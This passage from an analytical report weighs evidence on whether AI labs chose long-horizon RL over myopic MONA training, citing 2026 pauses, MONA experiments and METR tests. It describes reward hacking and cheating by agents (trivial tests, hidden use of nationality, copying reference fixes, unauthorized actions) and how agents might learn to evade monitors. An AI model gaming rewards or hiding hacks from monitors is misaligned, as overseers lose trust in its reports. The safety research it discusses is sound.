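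3. The third firm's test goes against long horizons. The two earlier choices give odds of (0.7/0.3)² = 5.4 to 1 in favor. Its own result reduces these to 2.3 to 1, or 70%, so it adopts long horizons anyway.
4. The fourth firm learns nothing from the third, which would have adopted them whatever its test found. It faces the same odds and makes the same choice, as does every firm after it.

The third firm acts rationally, but nobody else benefits from its test. If long horizons are no better, there is a 9% chance that the first two tests are both wrong and every later firm repeats the mistake.

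An observer who sees five firms adopt the method should therefore ask how many separate results their choices reflect:

| How the five firms decided | Independent results | Observer's confidence, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each followed only its own test | 5 | 98.6% |
| Two followed their own tests, and the others followed them | 2 | 84% |
| All relied on the same benchmark, which is right 70% of the time | 1 | 70% |

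Cascades are also easy to break. If the third firm published its unfavorable result, a fourth firm with another unfavorable result would be back at even odds and would stay out.

### From o1 to the agent models

AI developers could see each other's results as well as their choices. After OpenAI released o1, rivals could see its scores and use the product, and DeepSeek then published a method that worked. If RL on long reasoning had been useless, other developers would soon have found out. Blind imitation is therefore a poor explanation for why they adopted the combination of longer attempts, checkable rewards and more compute.

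Imitation better explains why competing labs adopted any single part of the training method than why they adopted the whole. A rival that sees a strong agent can't tell how much of its strength comes from passing credit back over many steps. If the rival copies the whole method and also gets a strong agent, it learns that the combination works, but not whether the long optimization horizon contributed anything.

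Few of the five developers behind the systems described earlier seem to have had independent evidence on this point. OpenAI built deep research early enough that it probably wasn't imitating others, but it hasn't published what it compared. DeepSeek tried step-level rewards, though only within single chains of thought. Cursor compared trained summaries with prompted ones, the KLong team lengthened its time limits in stages, and Alibaba compared ways of scheduling processors. This work may have given them good reasons to use the methods they chose, but none of it tested a shorter optimization horizon.

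The later developers also built on the work of earlier ones. KLong was trained to imitate attempts by Anthropic's Claude before its own RL began. QwenGyre ran its agents in Anthropic's Claude Code and used a credit rule close to DeepSeek's GRPO, so it also adopted full-episode credit.

Some developers have their own evidence about RL in general. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an article on the trade in training data, Mistral Large 4's major gains came from RL, whereas Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seems to have gained more from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good examples. Labs that were only following a fashion would have little reason to measure this. But comparing RL with imitation doesn't show how much either model gained from a longer horizon.

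Customer demand pushed developers in the same direction. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Anthropic's early focus on coding steadily attracted business customers. The company's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of it comes from businesses that pay by the token, and an agent that works for two hours uses far more tokens than a chatbot that writes one reply. A rival that noticed this growth had a strong reason to train agents for long tasks, whatever it believed about myopia. Several developers also reported scores on the same tests of finished work, such as SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so they relied partly on the same evidence.

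There are signs that labs now copy each other somewhat less in their choice of tasks. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes Chetan Rane, head of products for agents and RL environments at Scale AI, which sells training data. Rane said that a year earlier everyone had been trying to build basic intelligence and "keep up with one another", but that some labs were now concentrating on coding, others on business customers and perhaps others on consumers. The labs could still all be assigning credit in the same way.

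### The market for RL environments

An RL environment is a simulated setting where a model practices a task and gets a score. ChinaTalk gives the example of a developer that wants its model to make better slides. A vendor builds a copy of PowerPoint, then hires consultants and designers to write a rubric for grading the slides. For coding, vendors buy companies' software repositories, including records of old bugs and the engineers' fixes. The model gets the code as it was before a fix and has to find the bug.

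Spending on these products is large, but the figures are rough. Patel says in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that labs are spending billions of dollars on RL environments. Rane told Kantrowitz that more than half of Scale AI's training work involved RL in February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. ChinaTalk puts American vendors' data sales to Chinese labs at roughly half a billion dollars. Forbes gives a similar estimate of $500 million a year, but it covers data-labeling firms in general, and there is no separate figure for RL environments, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

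The economics of this market encourage labs to train on the same environments. Once a vendor has built an environment, selling another copy costs almost nothing, and the environment loses value as models improve, so the vendor wants to sell it quickly to as many labs as possible. ChinaTalk says Chinese labs have reportedly bought exactly the same environments as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those are good. It also says it saw data showing that Mercor, a large vendor, sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba, the developer of QwenGyre.

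Many training environments have bugs or reward the wrong behavior, so it is sensible for a lab to buy one that a successful rival has already bought and tested. But copying is also how an information cascade works, and if the first buyer missed a flaw, several labs will train on it.

Labs may also value environments because they can raise benchmark scores. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs with known fixes, much like the coding environments that ChinaTalk describes. A developer can therefore buy environments that train its model on almost exactly what the benchmark tests. A higher score could improve the model's launch enough to cover the cost, even if the score owed little to the model's general ability or to the horizon over which it learned.

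Patel describes the approach as a bet by the labs that training on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of environments, will produce general skills, such as making progress for weeks on an open-ended problem. He calls this an open empirical question, and Rane sees "fundamental limitations" in how far RL generalizes. If they are right, the spending is better evidence of the labs' hopes than of measured results.

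Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by spring 2026 the company was producing RL environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month, during which it flagged over 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. A company in that position has probably not compared several training horizons for each environment.

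On the other hand, fashion doesn't easily explain why American labs may pay up to four or five times as much for an exclusive environment. The premium makes sense if they expect that the environment would improve a rival's model as well as their own. Long rollouts are also expensive. ChinaTalk cites a study in which rollouts took more than 70% of the time spent on RL post-training.

High costs give labs a reason to test whether they need such long attempts. Suppose shorter attempts would save $80 million on a $200 million RL run, and a small comparison costs $4 million. The comparison is worth running if there is more than a 5% chance that shorter attempts would do just as well. So labs that keep paying for long attempts probably either ran such a test or think that chance is very small. But a small test can mislead. In the ScaleRL experiments, longer replies looked worse until about 35,000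 GPU-hours of training.

But the saving in this example comes from shorter episodes. Using one-step credit on the same two-hour attempts would save little running time and add the cost of an overseer. Labs' spending on long rollouts is good evidence that they value practice on long tasks, but weak evidence that they value crediting early actions for late results.

### Pauses and restarts in 2026

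Safety incidents interrupted RL training at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, and both companies had to decide whether resuming it was worth the higher cost.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in RL on the company's latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold longer. *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, reports that the company restarted a large frontier run on August 28 but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. Anthropic paused higher-risk RL environments for its unreleased models for several weeks. It had resumed most of its RL by August 31, but some environments remained paused until they received a manual review or a better monitor.

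OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on October 1. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI first tightened security and barred internet access.

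These interruptions were expensive. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". It said monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. If rollouts make up 70% of the cost of RL and all of them are monitored this way, the total cost rises by about 14%. The LessWrong post *anthropic has some alignment problems* describes Anthropic's RL pause as plausibly much more expensive than its pause in cybersecurity evaluations.

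Both companies resumed this training, which shows that they valued it at more than its new price. This is evidence against the idea that RL on agent tasks is merely fashionable. But the restarts don't show whether the companies preferred long-horizon to myopic training, because the alternative they rejected was a longer pause, and neither described a myopic version of the same runs as an option. Both companies also had environments, staff and release schedules built around the existing method, and the pauses applied to RL on short tasks as well as long ones.

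The pauses further weaken Shah's explanation that labs had too little reward hacking to need MONA. By August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both treated reward hacking as a serious danger and described changes to their training to reduce it. OpenAI was improving its reward models and training for honesty, and Anthropic had repaired its environments and rebuilt its review process. Neither mentioned limiting how far credit passes back from later steps. A developer that believed this limit would reduce performance only slightly had a good reason to try it. But a few weeks is a short time to redesign a frontier model's training, so both companies may have used the fixes they had ready.

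OpenAI's monitoring also gives a rough idea of how much compute a MONA overseer might need. Simple detectors check every token the model writes, and larger models analyze only what the detectors flag. A MONA overseer would probably need more than 20% extra compute, because it would have to evaluate every action and judge which of several harmless ones is most useful.

Anthropic's next delay has less to do with RL. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company postponed pre-training its next model from November to January at the earliest, and introduced a 14-day wait before it may use a new frontier model to help build later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors, which suggests that a few weeks matter a lot to these companies.

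### Profit and the cost of myopia

A company's choice shows at most what it expects to be profitable. Suppose a developer can use full-episode credit today, while training with approval would take three months to set up and $100 million in extra compute. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $2.7 billion a month. If a three-month delay cost a company of that size 5% of its revenue over those months, it would lose about $400 million. Let P be the value of any difference in performance between the two agents, positive if the one with full credit is better. The company should choose full credit whenever

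P + 400 + 100 > 0 (in millions of dollars)

The company would make this choice whenever P is above −500. That includes cases where the cost of myopia is large, where it is zero, and even where the myopic agent is worth $400 million more.

Developers' statements suggest that they keep their rivals in mind. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, on "an incredible feeling of urgency" about moving the sector forward and preparing for similar advances elsewhere. He was explaining tighter safety standards, so the remark suggests that OpenAI expected others to reach similar capabilities, but not that it was hurrying to beat them. The evidence about Anthropic is more direct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market filing as claiming that it will lose to rivals unless it "closes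 the loop", meaning that its AI systems improve their successors. A company with that plan needs agents that can do long research tasks, and may pay for them long before outside customers do.

An agent trained with MONA could also meet the demand for autonomy, so that demand gives labs a reason to prefer full-episode credit only if it produces better agents or gets them to market sooner.

### Disclosures that would carry more weight

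A developer could make its choice much more informative by publishing an internal comparison of full-episode credit and step-by-step approval, using equal compute and the same hours-long tasks. The developer would need to test the two resulting agents on held-out tasks, with checks that neither had trained against. Repeating the comparison at several sizes would help, since the better method can change with scale.

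The comparison's value would depend on when the developer ran it and how hard it tried to make approval work. A test run before the decision could have changed it, but a later test that compared a carefully tuned method with a quick attempt at approval would mostly confirm what the company already does. Reports of failed attempts would be especially useful, because one published result can change what later developers do, as with the third firm in the cascade.

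Simpler disclosures would help too. OpenAI could say how long the rollouts in its paused runs were and how it divided the reward among their steps. That would at least show whether its restarts involved credit over many steps. The most valuable information may be at Google DeepMind, which had MONA available because its own researchers developed it. If it tried MONA on a realistic Gemini agent and dropped it for poor performance, that would be stronger evidence than the choices of several companies that never tried it.

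## Whether higher scores mean better work

Most of the comparisons so far treat higher scores as better results, but reward hacking can raise a score without improving the work. In the MONA experiments, the researchers measured the outcome they wanted separately from the reward, so it is possible to distinguish better work from reward hacking.

### The same feedback with two horizons

Farquhar and colleagues trained agents with ordinary RL and with MONA in three small environments. Within each environment, the two methods used the same feedback and differed only in their optimization horizon.

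In the first environment, test-driven development, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests. A fixed copy of the model rated them from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The agent then wrote a program, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed. The researchers also had better tests for each problem, which they did not use in training.

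Over ten runs of each method, ordinary RL earned more measured reward on average, but its programs did worse on the held-out tests. After about 500 training steps, an ordinary RL agent asked for a program to sort a list of numbers wrote the same test ten times. The test used the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so the agent's program passed by returning its input unchanged. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary RL agent usually repeated one test and wrote a program that always returned the same value.

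The ratings for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. Some invented scores show how this led the two methods in opposite directions:

| What the agent does | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes varied tests and tries to solve the problem | 0.095 | 0.70 | 0.795 |
| Repeats one easy test and writes a trivial program | 0.085 | 1.00 | 1.085 |

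Ordinary RL credits the choice of tests with the total, so it favors the easy test by 0.29. MONA credits that choice only with the first column, so it favors the varied tests by 0.01. Even this small difference can be enough for the model to learn to choose the varied tests, because nothing under MONA favors the easy one.

But if the rater scored both sets of tests equally, training with MONA would not favor the better ones. Filan raised this problem with Lindner and pointed out that trivial tests are also the shortest to write. Lindner replied that the model would already tend to write reasonable tests at the start, and that training would not push it away from them. He also thought that the rater probably gave slightly higher scores to more comprehensive tests, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA's success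 here may therefore depend on a rater that scores ten copies of one test slightly lower than a more comprehensive set. Lindner considers such a rater a reasonable model of a person who can't judge tests perfectly.

In the second environment, the same model assessed invented loan applications, and a monitor penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality. The researchers had biased the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 without using nationality, and any higher average is a sign of unwanted behavior. MONA agents scored about 0.4. Ordinary RL agents scored higher, and their performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, which shows that they were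 using it even though the monitor almost never penalized them.

### Lengthening the horizon

With only two steps, these environments can't show what happens at horizons between one step and a long episode. For that, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a simulated 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. They wanted the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in both boxes. Apart from a penalty of 0.01 per step, the rewards are:

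| Behavior | Measured reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes in no boxes | 0 | 0 |
| Pushes in one box | 1 | 1 |
| Blocks the camera and pushes in both | 2 | 0 |

The grid is small enough for the researchers to calculate the best behavior at any optimization horizon, up to the full 50-step episode. They took the approval from a policy that behaves as intended. With a horizon of one step, the agent did not learn to block the camera, but as the horizon grew, it learned to do so from more starting positions.

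The researchers then added random errors to the approval, to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. One-step agents failed more often, and agents needed a longer horizon to do well. A longer horizon therefore trades safety for performance mostly when the overseer judges badly. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking.

Agents with very inaccurate approval hacked more than agents with no approval, although those without approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. In a version where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, the safe horizon was longer when the hack was harder. Developers would not normally know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a cautious estimate.

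MONA can train agents not to hack even when they try hacks during training. To test this, the researchers started a neural network from a policy that always hacked. MONA trained the hack away in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. In the coding environment, agents trained with either method tried hacks, but only ordinary RL reinforced them.

### When a model has to learn the approval

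In the grid, approval came from a policy that already solved the task, which no developer would have for a hard problem. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing this policy's approval with approval learned from examples. He trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behavior and the other whether it would lead to hacking. The approval was the difference between the two predictions.

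| Training | Hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from data the original team had released, so they are not a new replication, although he did rerun the exact calculations for the grid. Only the third row comes from new training. It used 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and he ran most settings only once.

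The agent with learned approval avoided hacking, but it also accomplished little. Its average return was −0.363, and wandering for all 50 steps without scoring would earn −0.5, so it probably ran out of time in most episodes. An agent this weak might be unable to hack even if its training encouraged it. Heath acknowledges this and says that longer training could improve the agent or bring hacking back. Ordinary RL with the same small training budget would be a useful control, because if that agent never hacked either, the zero in the third row would be no evidence for MONA.

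His classifiers also had to learn from examples of hacking. MONA is meant for cases in which nobody can recognize a hack, and a developer who could label hacks reliably might penalize them instead. The result is therefore a weak test of MONA, but it illustrates how far performance can fall when the approval is poor or the training is too short.

Approval can also lead to hacking again if it depends too closely on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed model make the final decision and used the reward for that decision as approval for the agent's first step. The agent soon learned to influence the decision with the applicant's nationality, even though it was trained with a one-step horizon.

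A human overseer could make a similar mistake. Filan gave the example of an AI that sets up a company structure that will make large profits dishonestly. An overseer who doesn't foresee the profits has no special reason to approve, and one who understands the whole scheme will reject it. But an overseer who correctly forecasts the profits without seeing where they come from might approve it. Lindner thought a single person was unlikely to judge this way, but agreed that it could happen with a prediction market, where some traders might spot the scheme and bet on its success. More accurate forecasts can therefore make MONA less safe if the overseer learns how well a plan will do but not why.

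### Tasks built to show hacking

Farquhar and colleagues write that they "jumped through a lot of hoops" to make reward hacking appear and be easy to observe. This was sensible for testing whether MONA prevents hacking, but the experiments can't show how often ordinary RL would lead to hacking in a developer's usual training, or how often MONA would give better results there.

In another environment, Farquhar and colleagues had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and expected ordinary RL to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried to cooperate and earned more when they did, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as MONA agents also did. The researchers attribute this to the learning setup and left the environment out of the main comparison. The three published successes are therefore partly a selection of cases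 where ordinary RL found the hack.

On the coding task, both agents also improved partly by recovering skills they already had. Gemini had been trained so heavily on similar problems that more RL would not have improved it, so the researchers suppressed its skills by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. The comparison between the agents is still fair, but it provides little evidence about whether MONA can teach a strong model to do something new.

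Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to lose measured reward in other settings, so they ask for more experiments on the trade-off between safety and performance. Lindner told Filan that MONA might plausibly improve real performance even with current methods, as it did in their environments. But he said that nobody trying to build a better coding agent would use their coding setup. He would first try to build the best possible agent for a real task, then look for the best way to apply MONA to it. Neither the original experiments nor Heath's extension does this, so they leave open whether MONA would raise or lower the quality of ordinary agent work.

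### Cheating by current agents

If capable agents rarely hacked outside such environments, measured reward would be a good enough guide. In June 2026, however, METR (2026) tried to estimate the task horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. It counts a model as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. The estimate depends almost entirely on what happens to the attempts that involved cheating:

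| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% task horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several informative long tasks, so the middle estimate has a wide interval.

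The lowest figure is the best one for estimating how often the model will do a task as asked. It may still underestimate what the model can do, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. The 270-hour figure measures how well the model gets passing scores by any means. METR did not believe the model was far more capable than other leading models, given its results on other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

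METR normally counts cheating as failure, so its earlier estimates already exclude the cheating it detected. The rise in task horizons since 2024 therefore can't be dismissed as more cheating, although undetected cheating could explain some of it. The result also doesn't show that long-horizon training made GPT-5.6 Sol cheat. METR tested the finished model, and it notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

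OpenAI reported in July 2026 that persistence helped its internal long-running model solve difficult problems but also led it to take unauthorized actions. One clear benefit came in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's model found a better schedule for lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model being trained. Six later record submissions cited its work. Because other people could reuse the result and build on it, it is better evidence of useful work than a score on an internal test.

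The model can therefore do more of both what people want and what they don't want. A myopic version might have done less of both, but we can't estimate how much less from OpenAI's account.

### Keeping the long horizon and improving the reward

Developers can try to fix reward hacking without shortening the optimization horizon. They can improve the tests, remove leaked answers from the environment, and withhold reward when a monitor catches an agent cheating.

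*The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that this can work. It compares Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo with and without a monitor for hacking on three versions of SWE-Bench. The third row below adds the first two:

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without hacking | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed by hacking | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Total that passed | 68.79% | 61.09% |
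| Attempts that involved hacking | 37.76% | 1.31% |

With the monitor, the passing rate fell by 7.7 points, while the rate of honest solutions rose by 20.3. A developer who looked only at the passing rate would have chosen the worse agent. MONA's coding experiment showed the same pattern, but here the improvement came from correcting the reward. Hacking is therefore a weaker reason to accept a short horizon than the MONA experiments alone suggest, at least when developers can recognize the hacks.

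*The Verification Horizon* describes checking new samples of the agent's attempts throughout training and updating the list of suspicious patterns, because a better model may find new hacks. Any hack that nobody recognizes still counts as an honest solution in the table.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a broader effort by Xiaomi, which trained the model on examples based on earlier hacks, cleaned up the training environments, screened them for exploits and audited the training as it ran. Xiaomi found many possible exploits that it had not seen during training and that its existing cleanup did not cover. This is good evidence that closer inspection helps, but also that an environment that seems clean may still contain exploits.

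A common hack in such training is to find an existing fix for a bug and submit it as new work. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) also reports agents that obtained the reference code directly instead of solving the problem. Credit would work as follows if an agent did this in two steps:

1. The agent finds the existing fix. Ordinary RL reinforces this step because the tests pass later. MONA reinforces it only if the overseer approves of it at the time.
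2. The agent submits the fix, and the tests pass. Both methods may reinforce this step, because the reward arrives immediately.

MONA would remove one of the two incentives, even if the overseer didn't realize that the agent was cheating. But an overseer who mistook the search for ordinary research might approve of it, and the agent would learn the hack anyway. The developer would still need a monitor for the second step.

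### Where monitoring may fail

Whether a monitor discourages hacking also depends on how hard the task is. Suppose a hack always passes the tests, and the agent gets 1 point for passing and 0 if the monitor catches it. Hacking then pays better than honest work whenever the chance of escaping the monitor is higher than the chance of solving the task honestly. If the developer subtracts a point for each hack that the monitor catches, the agent needs a much better chance of escape:

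| Honest success rate | Hacking pays above this escape rate, if a caught hack earns 0 | The same, if a caught hack earns −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 70% |
| 10% | 10% | 55% |
| 2% | 2% | 51% |

A monitor that misses 5% of hacks is enough to make honest work more rewarding than hacking in the first two rows. But on a task that the agent can solve honestly only 2% of the time, hacking remains more rewarding unless detected hacks are penalized. Long tasks often have low success rates, so monitoring without penalties may be least effective where developers most want long-horizon training to help. With penalties, however, false alarms punish honest work.

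These calculations treat the escape rate as fixed, but training may raise it by reinforcing the hacks that the monitor misses. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to spread. They expect ordinary RL may eventually teach capable agents to hide a hack instead of giving it up. A MONA agent has less reason to learn this, because its training doesn't credit a disguised early step for a reward that arrives later. It could still learn to disguise a step from the overseer judging that step.

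Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment supports this argument less than it first appears to. In one run, they accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality. The ordinary RL agent still used nationality without mentioning it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary RL can lead an agent to hide its use of forbidden information, but not that pressure from the monitor caused the hiding.

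For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues themselves recommended trying better monitoring and detection before MONA. They thought MONA would probably be unnecessary until agents could hide important hacks or prevent people from correcting them. They made an exception for safety properties so important that a developer couldn't accept even a low rate of hidden failures.

OpenAI kept its long-running model and chose to monitor it. While internal access was paused, the company built tests from the incidents and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring limited access. These results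 are encouraging, but they are the company's own assessment and mostly cover kinds of failure it already knew about.

Low rates of detected hacking will become harder to interpret as developers train against the hacking they detect. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so visible, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice worse ones. If later models show far fewer faults, METR says it could become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. METR also approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's chain of thought, which reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions there.

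A developer could apply the same idea to monitors by using one to correct the reward and keeping another out of training. If both detect less hacking over time, the agent is probably becoming more honest, but if only the first does, the agent is probably learning to evade that monitor.
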